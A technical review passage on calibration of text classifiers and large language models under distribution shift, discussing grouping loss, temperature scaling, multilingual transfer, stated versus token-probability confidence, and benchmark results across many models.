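The variance of Q can be estimated from two labels per image, without a tree or set of features. Suppose that labels agree with the network's answer 60% of the time at some confidence level. If every image has Q = 0.6, both labels agree with the network for 36% of the images and the variance is zero. If Q is 1 for 60% of the images and 0 for the rest, both labels agree with the network for 60% of the images and the variance is 0.24.

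*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses this idea in a simulation of borderline patients. Some have true probabilities near 0.5, while others belong to one of two hidden subtypes, with probabilities near 0.12 and 0.88. Both groups average 0.5, so they can't be distinguished from single labels. The probability that two labels for the same patient are both positive is about 0.25 in the first group and 0.40 in the second.

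For photographs, the two labels would have to come from two people who don't see each other's answers, so Q would refer to one person's answer rather than a majority vote. A few thousand images with two labels each would be enough to estimate a network's average grouping loss, but not to identify which images cause it.

### When hidden errors change decisions

Grouping loss does harm only if knowing Q would lead to a different decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculated how much it must cost at least, for someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold t. Let G be the grouping loss at a given score. If C is at least t, the expected cost of not knowing Q is at least

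U × max(0, G − (1 − C)(C − t))

where U is the scale of the gains and losses at stake. If C is below t, C(t − C) takes the place of (1 − C)(C − t).

For the bin with C = 0.6 and G = 0.04, a threshold of 0.6 gives a loss of at least 0.04 × U. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula's lower bound is zero, because the same average and variance could arise if 80% of the images had Q = 0.5 and the rest had Q = 1, and acting would then be right for all of them. If the regions are instead at 0.8 and 0.4, half the images fall below the threshold of 0.5, and acting on them is a mistake that can't be detected from the score.

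A lower bound on grouping loss is safe to use in this formula, because an underestimate of G only lowers the guaranteed minimum cost. The 2025 paper also gives an upper limit on the cost, but if the tree has missed most of the grouping loss, as it may have on ordinary photographs, the true cost can exceed the limit calculated from its result. A developer can therefore use the formulas to show that recalibration is not enough for a given threshold, but can't use them to show that it is enough unless the estimate of grouping loss is close to the true value.

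## Text classifiers moved to new topics and genres

The newsgroup experiment of the 2019 benchmark couldn't measure calibration on new topics, because those posts belonged to none of the classes. To measure it, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another where the same answers are still possible. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers with about 110 million weights each. Both had learned to fill in missing words in large text collections, RoBERTa with more text and more training steps. The tests covered three tasks:

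- In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Training used SNLI, whose sentences mostly describe photographs, and testing used MNLI, which covers several genres.
- In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. Training used pairs of questions from the website Quora, and testing used pairs of tweets.
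- In commonsense completion, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Training used a dataset called SWAG, and testing used HellaSWAG, which its makers built to exploit the weaknesses of pre-trained models.

The table gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. ESIM is an older network with 4 million weights and no such pre-training.

| Test data | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
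|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 88.3 / 1.3 | 90.0 / 2.5 | 91.2 / 1.9 |
| MNLI (new) | 60.9 / 12.8 | 73.5 / 7.0 | 78.8 / 3.6 |
| Quora (familiar) | 87.8 / 3.7 | 90.3 / 2.7 | 91.1 / 2.3 |
| Twitter (new) | 84.0 / 8.4 | 87.6 / 8.5 | 86.7 / 9.6 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 52.1 / 7.0 | 79.4 / 2.5 | 82.5 / 1.8 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 32.1 / 19.6 | 34.5 / 12.6 | 41.7 / 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that pre-trained models are generally better calibrated on new data. This holds for MNLI and HellaSWAG, but on tweets ESIM was slightly better calibrated than both pre-trained models.

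The ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so the table also puts bounds on mean confidence. RoBERTa's was at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG, so it fell by at least 27 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 41. Calibration can also worsen when accuracy falls only slightly. On tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only four points, but its ECE quadrupled. If it was overconfident at every confidence level there, its mean confidence was about 96%, higher than on the familiar Quora questions, where it can't have exceeded 93.5%.

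### Temperature scaling and label smoothing on new text

Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on held-out data from the training domain. They also trained separate models with label smoothing, setting the target probability for the correct answer to 0.9. The table gives the ECE in percent for the plain model, the same model after temperature scaling, and the label-smoothed model without scaling.

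| Test data | BERT: plain / scaled / smoothed | RoBERTa: plain / scaled / smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.5 / 1.1 / 7.1 | 1.9 / 0.8 / 6.4 |
| MNLI (new) | 7.0 / 3.6 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 1.5 / 4.5 |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.7 / 1.0 / 6.3 | 2.3 / 0.9 / 6.1 |
| Twitter (new) | 8.5 / 7.2 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 7.9 / 8.9 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.5 / 0.9 / 10.0 | 1.8 / 0.8 / 8.8 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 12.6 / 12.8 / 5.7 | 11.9 / 11.2 / 2.1 |

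Temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE on MNLI but did little on tweets and almost nothing on HellaSWAG. This is because the best temperature was between 1.0 and 1.4 on the familiar data and on MNLI, but between 2.8 and 3.6 on tweets and HellaSWAG. A developer with labels only from the familiar data can't tell whether new data will behave like MNLI or like the other two.

Label smoothing lowered ECE in five of the six tests on new data but made it much higher on familiar data. Smoothed models start out underconfident, and Minderer and colleagues found that a similar benefit on corrupted images disappeared after temperature scaling. In Desai and Durrett's results, the benefit remained after temperature scaling on tweets and HellaSWAG, but the scaling evidently didn't work as intended. It raised the smoothed models' ECE on familiar data from 6–10% to 8–11%, although a temperature fitted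 to the actual labels should have removed most of the underconfidence. Desai and Durrett may have fitted it to the smoothed targets instead. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether smoothing helps a properly recalibrated model.

### Benchmarks with harder shifts

Desai and Durrett deliberately chose tasks on which accuracy drops a lot. Many other studies of text used shifts too mild to test a model properly, according to *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, BOSS, has 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one large dataset for training and three different ones for testing, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For sentiment analysis, the model learns from Amazon reviews, and one of the test sets consists of sentences that people wrote to mislead such models. A second benchmark, *GLUE-X*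 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has 13 test datasets for eight tasks. Both benchmarks were built to measure how well models perform on new data, but the same pairs of datasets could also be used to measure calibration.

Calibration may depend on which dataset in a pair is used for training and which for testing. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reversed one of Desai and Durrett's tests by training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. It used a larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The ECE was 10.2%, nearly three times what Desai and Durrett had measured in the other direction. The comparison is loose because model size and training method also differ, but one might have expected training on MNLI's several genres to make a model better calibrated on a new one.

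Averaging five such models lowered the ECE to 6.2%, and the paper's own method, which averages over plausible values of the additional matrices, lowered it to 5.3%. Ensembles can therefore help text models that share their pre-trained weights, although they didn't help DistilBERT in Seligmann and colleagues' tests.

### BART on five unseen topics

These results are all ECEs, which miss errors that cancel out within a confidence level. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such errors in a public text classifier based on BART, a transformer pre-trained to restore damaged text. The classifier had been fine-tuned for inference on MNLI and then for topic classification on Yahoo Answers, a website where people posted questions. Each input pairs a question's title with a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", and the model outputs the probability that the statement is true.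 The Yahoo Answers fine-tuning used 700,000 questions on five of the site's ten topics. Because the statement names the topic in words, the model can also score the other five, and every question has a correct topic.

| Topics | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping bound | Grouping bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seen in fine-tuning | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Five unseen | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

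The calibration losses correspond to a typical gap between score and frequency of 16 percentage points on seen topics and 30 on unseen ones, so the model was poorly calibrated even on the topics it had learned. The grouping bound of 0.015 means that the true probabilities within a score level have a standard deviation of at least 12 points. For example, if half the statements at one score level are true, the rate could be 62% in one half of that group and 38% in the other.

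Isotonic regression, fitted on half of the labelled examples from the unseen topics, removed the calibration loss but did not change the lower bound on grouping loss. With an accuracy of 71.1%, the Brier score after perfect recalibration is at most 0.205, so grouping loss accounts for at least 7% of it. The share was about a quarter for ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-R, but the two figures are hard to compare because the text experiment split each bin into only two regions, while the image experiment allowed many. The text estimate therefore probably misses more of the grouping loss.

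The experiment used one model and one of the 252 ways to choose five training topics out of ten. It can establish that errors of this kind also occur in text classifiers, but it is less clear whether unfamiliarity causes them. The five unseen topics may be a more uneven group, since a question about sports is easier to recognise than one about society and culture. Training a second model on those five topics and testing it on the original five would help separate the two explanations.

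The labels add further uncertainty because each question has only one topic. "This text is about education" counts as false for a question about school sports that is filed under sports. The model's 71.1% accuracy on unseen topics is also hard to interpret, because Perez-Lebel and colleagues don't give the share of true statements in the test. If they paired every question with all five statements, only 20% would be true, and answering "false" every time would be 80% accurate. If half of the statements were true, 71.1% would be well above chance.

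### Training in English, testing in other languages

Translating a labelled dataset is the closest equivalent in text to corrupting a photograph, because the wording changes while the correct answer should stay the same. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mBERT and the larger XLM-R on English data and tested them in other languages. Both models were pre-trained on about 100 languages. Three of the four test sets are translations, and the fourth consists of Amazon reviews written in each language.

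| Task | Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | XLM-R | 7.3% | 13.3% | 19.1% (Swahili) |
| Inference | mBERT | 5.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% (Thai) |
| Cause and effect | XLM-R | 14.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% (Swahili) |
| Cause and effect | mBERT | 23.4% | 23.5% | 29.0% (Swahili) |
| Product reviews | XLM-R | 7.2% | 9.7% | 13.5% (Chinese) |
| Product reviews | mBERT | 9.4% | 11.1% | 17.3% (Japanese) |
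| Paraphrases | XLM-R | 1.9% | 4.3% | 5.9% (Japanese) |
| Paraphrases | mBERT | 3.6% | 10.3% | 15.7% (Korean) |

mBERT's error on inference averaged 12.3% but was more than three times as high for Thai, so a company that looked only at the average would be unprepared for Thai text.

For XLM-R, ECE was lower in languages with more pre-training text and in languages closer to English. On the inference task, ECE had a correlation of −0.80 with the logarithm of the amount of text and −0.88 with similarity to English in sentence structure. Both correlations were about half as strong for product reviews, where they were computed from just five languages. Languages closer to English also tend to have more text available, so we can't tell from these figures which factor matters more. Swahili had the least pre-training text of the languages tested, and the dozens of supported languages with even less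 may well do worse.

Fitting a temperature on English alone halved XLM-R's average calibration error on natural language inference, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Fitting it on the target language instead lowered the error only slightly further, to 5.4%. Much of the error in other languages is therefore overconfidence that an English test would already reveal. On the cause-and-effect task, neither temperature brought the average below 15%, while label smoothing alone reduced it from 20.1% to 5.5%.

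Further fine-tuning on labelled examples in the target language also lowered mBERT's average error on inference, from 12.3% to 3.1%. Ahuja and colleagues used at most 2,500 such examples per language. They advise against this method when there are very few examples, because fine-tuning on the 100 available for cause and effect reduced accuracy. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) reports that translating the training data improved the calibration of both models on question answering.

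### Ten collections of emotional posts

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive recent test of fine-tuned models. The test uses ten collections of social media posts and comments in five languages, reduced to four emotions: joy, sadness, anger and fear. The models are two versions of XLM-R already trained to recognise emotions, XLM-EMO on real posts and tabularisai on synthetic ones. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one collection at a time and tested it on all the others, leaving out two collections for XLM-EMO because its original training data included them.

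| Model and training data | ECE | ECE, recalibrated | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-EMO, same collection | 13.4% | 5.2% | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| XLM-EMO, another collection | 19.5% | 5.9% | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| tabularisai, same collection | 12.9% | 4.7% | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| tabularisai, another collection | 22.6% | 5.9% | 0.527 | 0.440 |

Even on familiar data, the ECE is about five times as high as for BERT and RoBERTa in 2020. The training sets may be one reason. Most had 1,300 to 4,300 posts, compared with hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs in SNLI. Piccolo and colleagues trained on these posts for up to 20 epochs. They also kept the version with the best classification results on validation data, regardless of its confidence. They weighted rare emotions more heavily in training, but removing the effect of those weights didn't improve calibration.

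The recalibrated figures use a temperature fitted on labelled posts from the test collection itself. A temperature fitted on test posts from the training collection left the ECE on new collections at 10 to 12%. Recalibrating these models on old data therefore removes about half of the calibration error, and using labels from the new data removes about half of what is left.

After recalibration, XLM-EMO's Brier score is still 0.105 worse when the model was trained on a different collection from the test posts, and tabularisai's is 0.168 worse. Each comparison uses the same test posts, so the irreducible loss is the same and these differences must be avoidable loss. Part may be grouping loss, and part may be errors in how the models divide probability among the four emotions, which a single temperature can't correct.

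### When the labels change their meaning

Blurring a photograph doesn't change its label, but a new text dataset usually comes with new annotators and new labelling rules. In Desai and Durrett's data, two Quora questions count as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, while two tweets, according to the paper, count as paraphrases if they link to the same web page. Two such tweets can make different points about the page. Some of RoBERTa's 9.6% ECE on tweets may therefore reflect the change in definition (concept shift, as defined earlier) rather than a failure to understand tweets.

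Piccolo and colleagues found signs of the same problem. The best training data for a test collection often came from the same corpus in another language, such as French posts for German ones in a Facebook corpus. This suggests that shared sources and labelling rules matter more than a shared language. One collection, GoEmotions, merges many positive feelings into "joy", which may not match the everyday use of the word. A model without any training on these collections labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful GoEmotions test posts as anger, compared with 126 for a model fine-tuned on GoEmotions. Piccolo and colleagues consider the labelling rule a likely but unproven explanation.

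To separate the two causes, a developer could have people relabel a few hundred of the new texts by the old rules. If the model is calibrated against those labels, the definition has changed. The scores still aren't usable, because the decisions depend on the new definition, so retraining on the new labels is a better fix than looking for a model that copes better with unfamiliar wording.

Sometimes the definitions hold and only a label shift occurs. In an example from Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, a bank sorts customer messages, and after a service outage the share of complaints rises from 10% to 40%. If complaints read the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a given message is a complaint by six:

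(0.4 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.9) = 6

A message that a calibrated model scored at 0.50 now has a probability of 0.86. This shift is easier to correct than most because the bank can estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled messages and adjust every score in the same way.

### Confident errors from shortcuts

A text classifier can do well on familiar data by relying on single words. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2020 study by Moon and colleagues, in which pre-trained models based confident answers on keywords from the training data instead of on how the words relate to one another. The models stayed overconfident on unfamiliar texts that contained those keywords.

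Word overlap can mislead a paraphrase detector in the same way. "The tenant sued the landlord" and "The landlord sued the tenant" contain the same words but describe different lawsuits. Suppose that 90% of the training pairs with nearly identical wording are true paraphrases, and that the model gives every such pair a score of 0.9. The model is calibrated on these pairs, so an ordinary test on familiar data would show no problem. But if a careful reader could classify every pair correctly, the grouping loss at that score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. On legal documents where only half of such pairs are paraphrases, the model still outputs 0.9, and the calibration loss becomes (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16.

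Heavy noise or blur destroys much of what an image classifier relies on, which usually lowers its confidence. A change of topic or genre can leave the misleading words intact, so a text classifier's confidence may not fall. Before using a text classifier on new material, a developer can write a few dozen pairs like the two lawsuits, with the usual cues but the opposite answer, and check whether the scores change.

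## Large language models used as classifiers

Large language models learn to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the prompt lists the permitted answers, the model works as a classifier for almost any task without fine-tuning. Unlike the fine-tuned classifiers of the last section, which output one probability per class, a language model outputs a probability for every token it could write next, so the user has to choose how to turn that output into a confidence score.

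### One question, three confidence scores

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of asking a model who the third president of the United States was. Suppose the options are A for James Monroe, B for Thomas Jefferson, C for John Adams and D for George Washington. With invented numbers, the three usual methods work like this:

- Token probability: the user reads off how likely each letter is to come next. The model gives 0.60 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.10 to A and 0.05 to D, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens, such as "The". Dividing by the letters' total of 0.90 gives B a confidence of 0.67.
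- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, and the model writes "B, 0.95".
- Agreement: the user asks the same question ten times, drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities. Six of the ten answers are B, so the confidence is 0.6.

When the model replies with only a letter, agreement across samples is a noisy estimate of the token probability. With ten samples and a true value of 0.67, its standard deviation is 0.15. The two differ more when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The answer usually appears in the reasoning before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability is close to 1 whatever the answer is. If six of ten lines of reasoning end at Jefferson, the token probability may be 0.99 each time, while agreement is 0.6. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence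 Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. They also could not get usable token probabilities from two of the commercial models they tested.

A variant of the first method, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence in that answer. It also works for answers that aren't on a list.

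### What counts as a shift

Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar, as they can when a model trained on ImageNet is shown a cartoon. Researchers therefore change something they can control or whose date they know, such as the subject (from reading comprehension to logic puzzles), the language or the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

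Questions about recent events offer another test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that most of the model's training data ends in September 2021, with a small amount from later. A question about a 2022 election is therefore almost certainly new to the model, whereas a question from a public test set may have been in its training data.

A user may fit a temperature or another correction on one task and apply it to a different one. This change of task is the easiest shift to study because the user has both datasets.

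### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with between 0.8 and 52 billion weights that had been pre-trained only to continue text. They found that the largest models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, as long as the prompt showed lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. According to the GPT-4 report, the pre-trained GPT-4 was also highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The post-training that turned it into an assistant made its calibration significantly worse.

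Training objectives explain much of the difference in calibration between pre-trained and post-trained models. Pre-training minimises the logarithmic loss on the next token, a proper scoring rule whose expected value is lowest when the model gives each token its true probability. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Suppose answer B is right with probability 0.6 and answer C with probability 0.4, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always answering B earns 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's probability for B towards 1.

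Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on three test sets. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

A post-trained model can be better calibrated than its predecessor. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the exam questions where its answer had a probability of about 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where its own answer had that probability.

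### Instruction-tuned models on MMLU

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared pre-trained ("base") models with instruction-tuned versions, which are post-trained to follow requests. They tested the tuned versions both with the same plain prompt as the base models and with the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the model's. The table gives results for token probabilities on MMLU, with accuracy and Brier score for the base model and the tuned model in chat format.

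| Model | Accuracy in %: base / tuned | ECE in %: base | ECE in %: tuned, plain prompt | ECE in %: tuned, chat format | Brier score: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8 / 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 0.171 / 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0 / 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 0.123 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7 / 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 0.171 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4 / 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 0.114 / 0.143 |
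| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5 / 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 0.197 / 0.416 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0 / 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 0.142 / 0.245 |

(The paper describes these measures as covering all four options of each question. But at 58.1% accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options can't exceed 0.36, so the figures probably refer to the chosen answer only.)

Tuning made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average it raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. The small Gemma, an extreme case, was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had an ECE of 42.1%, about what it would get by giving every answer 100% confidence. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would let nearly all its mistakes through. A high temperature might still recover useful information from such scores, since 0.99 and 0.9999 look alike in a plot but their implied probabilities of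 error differ by a factor of 100.

Asking the tuned models for their confidence did not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the prompt presented the option as the model's own earlier answer, and to between about 135% and 243% when the option appeared in the user's message.

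This suggests that calibration could be improved simply by copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. However, three quarters of the options in this test are wrong, so any wording that lowers confidence in general will seem to help. The gains on open questions are better evidence, averaging 8 to 14 points on school mathematics problems and 6 to 8 on questions about common misconceptions. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same effect on MMLU, with gains of 8 to 11 points.

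### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Michael and colleagues asked 11 chat and reasoning models to state a probability for each option or answer. Reasoning models are trained to write out long solutions before they answer. Over six sets of questions, stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. Results differed widely by subject. Each cell below gives accuracy, then stated confidence, in percent. The logic and reading questions come from law school and college admission tests.

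| Model | Logic | Reading | Science | Yes-or-no trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 36 / 86 | 93 / 79 | 97 / 92 | 85 / 93 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B (chat) | 38 / 90 | 92 / 86 | 95 / 95 | 79 / 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 45 / 71 | 99 / 83 | 97 / 92 | 84 / 92 |
| GPT-o3 (reasoning) | 97 / 82 | 98 / 76 | 98 / 83 | 86 / 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 97 / 98 | 99 / 93 | 98 / 95 | 85 / 99 |

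GPT-4o was more confident on logic questions, where it was right about a third of the time, than on reading questions, where it was nearly always right. Recalibrating it on reading questions would raise its confidence and make its calibration on logic even worse. Only 86 logic questions remained after data cleaning, so the accuracies on logic have a standard error of about five points, but GPT-4o's confidence exceeded its accuracy there by 50 points. GPT-o3 was underconfident on all four sets, so we can't assume that a particular model will be overconfident on a particular task.

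The sixth set, LifeEval, is unusual because the true probabilities are known from official US life tables. Models are given a person's sex and current age, and they must guess the age at death and estimate the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For guesses within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the range widened, but much less than the true probability did. Michael and colleagues point out that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and that this pattern arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

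Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 3.7% compared with 15.0% for the chat models. Memorization may explain some of this gap, since about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 clearly used specific values from the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 4.0%, so reasoning probably helps by itself.

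Stated confidence also tends to be coarse. In the same test, 91% of the chat models' confidence scores and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. A model that writes "95%" after thousands of questions puts them all in one level set, which can include both easy and hard questions.

### Models released since late 2025

Brier scores still vary widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation. Stating 50% every time would give 0.25 on the two-class version of the score. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

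In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 12%, but at the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was under 1% and Gemini 3.1's was 12%. A user who acts only on the most confident answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's ratings but not on Gemini 3.1's. The older Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model in the test but had an ECE of 27%.

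*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on open-ended questions that it had to research. This is not strictly classification, but the result matters for anyone who plans to use a confidence threshold. Nearly all of the model's stated confidences were between 90 and 100%. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct.

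Developers train reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and the model gets no reward for expressing doubt. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), confidence rises during this training and overconfidence on mathematics gets worse. Rewarding accurate confidence as well can fail to fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that if a model writes nearly the same high number every time, reinforcement learning gets little data on the reward for lower numbers. The paper first fine-tunes the model to use a wide range of numbers, based on how often its own sampled answers are right, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate output for confidence instead of having the model write a number, so training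 can correct the confidence directly.

### Famous people, obscure people and grouping loss

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, 2024) looked for errors that cancel out among answers with the same confidence level. They built their questions from YAGO, a database of facts about people, organisations and works. Using a fixed template, they turned about 10,000 database entries into questions for each of three kinds of fact: a person's year of birth, a company's founder and a song's composer. The database also records features such as nationality, and they measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to it.

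Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral, which are all open and now old. They measured confidence both by asking the model to state it as a number and by using SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further answers to the same question. A separate language-inference model estimates the probability that each further answer contradicts the first, and the confidence is one minus the average of these probabilities. A language-inference model also judged whether answers matched the database, and a manual check of 50 judgements found no errors.

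Agreement worked far better than asking the models to state their confidence. On years of birth, the stated confidence of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model typically differed from the observed frequency of correct answers by 83 percentage points, compared with 8 points for agreement. With agreement, Mistral's calibration curve for 5,000 people was close to the diagonal. But when Chen and colleagues split the people by nationality, the scores were satisfactory for Americans and French people and badly wrong for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Across the three kinds of fact, the models were more overconfident about obscure subjects. At the same score, answers about popular subjects were right more often than average.

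The grouping bound, estimated with a decision tree as for the ImageNet networks, misses most of this. It is only 0.001 for Mistral's agreement scores on years of birth. If a group makes up 1% of the questions and its scores are off by 30 points, it adds 0.0009 to the loss, so the average can be tiny even when the scores for one nationality are very misleading.

To correct the scores, Chen and colleagues used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups based on the model's internal representation of each question. They then fitted a separate isotonic regression in each group. The table compares this method with a single isotonic regression for all questions about composers. Chen and colleagues sum their losses over both classes, so the table shows half their values to match the scale used for the image networks.

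| Model and confidence | Brier score: original / one correction / by group | Grouping bound: original / one correction / by group |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stated | 0.642 / 0.171 / 0.133 | 0.048 / 0.046 / 0.004 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement | 0.121 / 0.101 / 0.095 | 0.005 / 0.006 / 0.000 |
| LLaMA 7B, stated | 0.434 / 0.150 / 0.144 | 0.011 / 0.011 / 0.007 |
| LLaMA 7B, agreement | 0.293 / 0.170 / 0.135 | 0.023 / 0.044 / 0.005 |

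The single correction produced most of the improvement in the Brier score but left the grouping bound the same or higher, as expected from the earlier proof. Correcting by group removed most of what the tree could detect. The extra gain was small on years of birth and founders, where the bounds were initially lower. For Mistral's agreement scores on years of birth, the Brier score was about 0.051 with either correction.

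The method needs many labelled questions and access to the model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models don't provide. Chen and colleagues used half of their data, about 5,000 questions per kind of fact, to fit the corrections. They also tested the method on four public question sets with at most 1,000 questions each. On the two sets that require long answers, about medicine and common misconceptions, correcting by group gave a worse Brier score than the single correction. They conclude that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions, but its calibration loss was higher than the single correction's on all four sets, including the two with short factual answers. A shortage of data may explain the results just as well, because each group had only about 60 labelled questions if they split these sets in the same way.

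No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly on current models, so it is unknown whether the same nationalities, or any, are affected today. Work on the general problem continues. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for regions of input where a model's scores are wrong even when its overall calibration looks good. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) requires calibration within each of a set of groups, such as medical questions, that may overlap.

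### Do learned confidence scores carry over to other tasks?

A developer can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer will be correct, instead of relying on the model's own scores. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar by adding an extra output to their largest model and fine-tuning the whole network. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target, which estimates the model's true probability of answering that question correctly.

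They then applied the trained model to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the Brier score. The AUROC is the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't (0.5 is chance).

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
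| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Short computer programs | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the scores learned from trivia ranked the questions very well but had the wrong overall level, which a few labelled examples could correct. On the last-word task, the scores were uniformly low and ranked the questions barely better than chance, so recalibration could not have made them useful. The school mathematics problems were not in the training data for either column, so the improvement there shows that training on several tasks helps with an unfamiliar one. However, calibration remained poor because scores that had been mostly underconfident became overconfident.

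In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on questions about common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. At 0.39, wrong answers get the higher score more often than right ones. Probes fitted on each new set did much better, so the model's activations did contain information about which answers were right, but along a different direction from the one the first probes used. Fitting on three sets together and testing on another raised the AUROC by 23 to 42 points for three instruction-tuned models.

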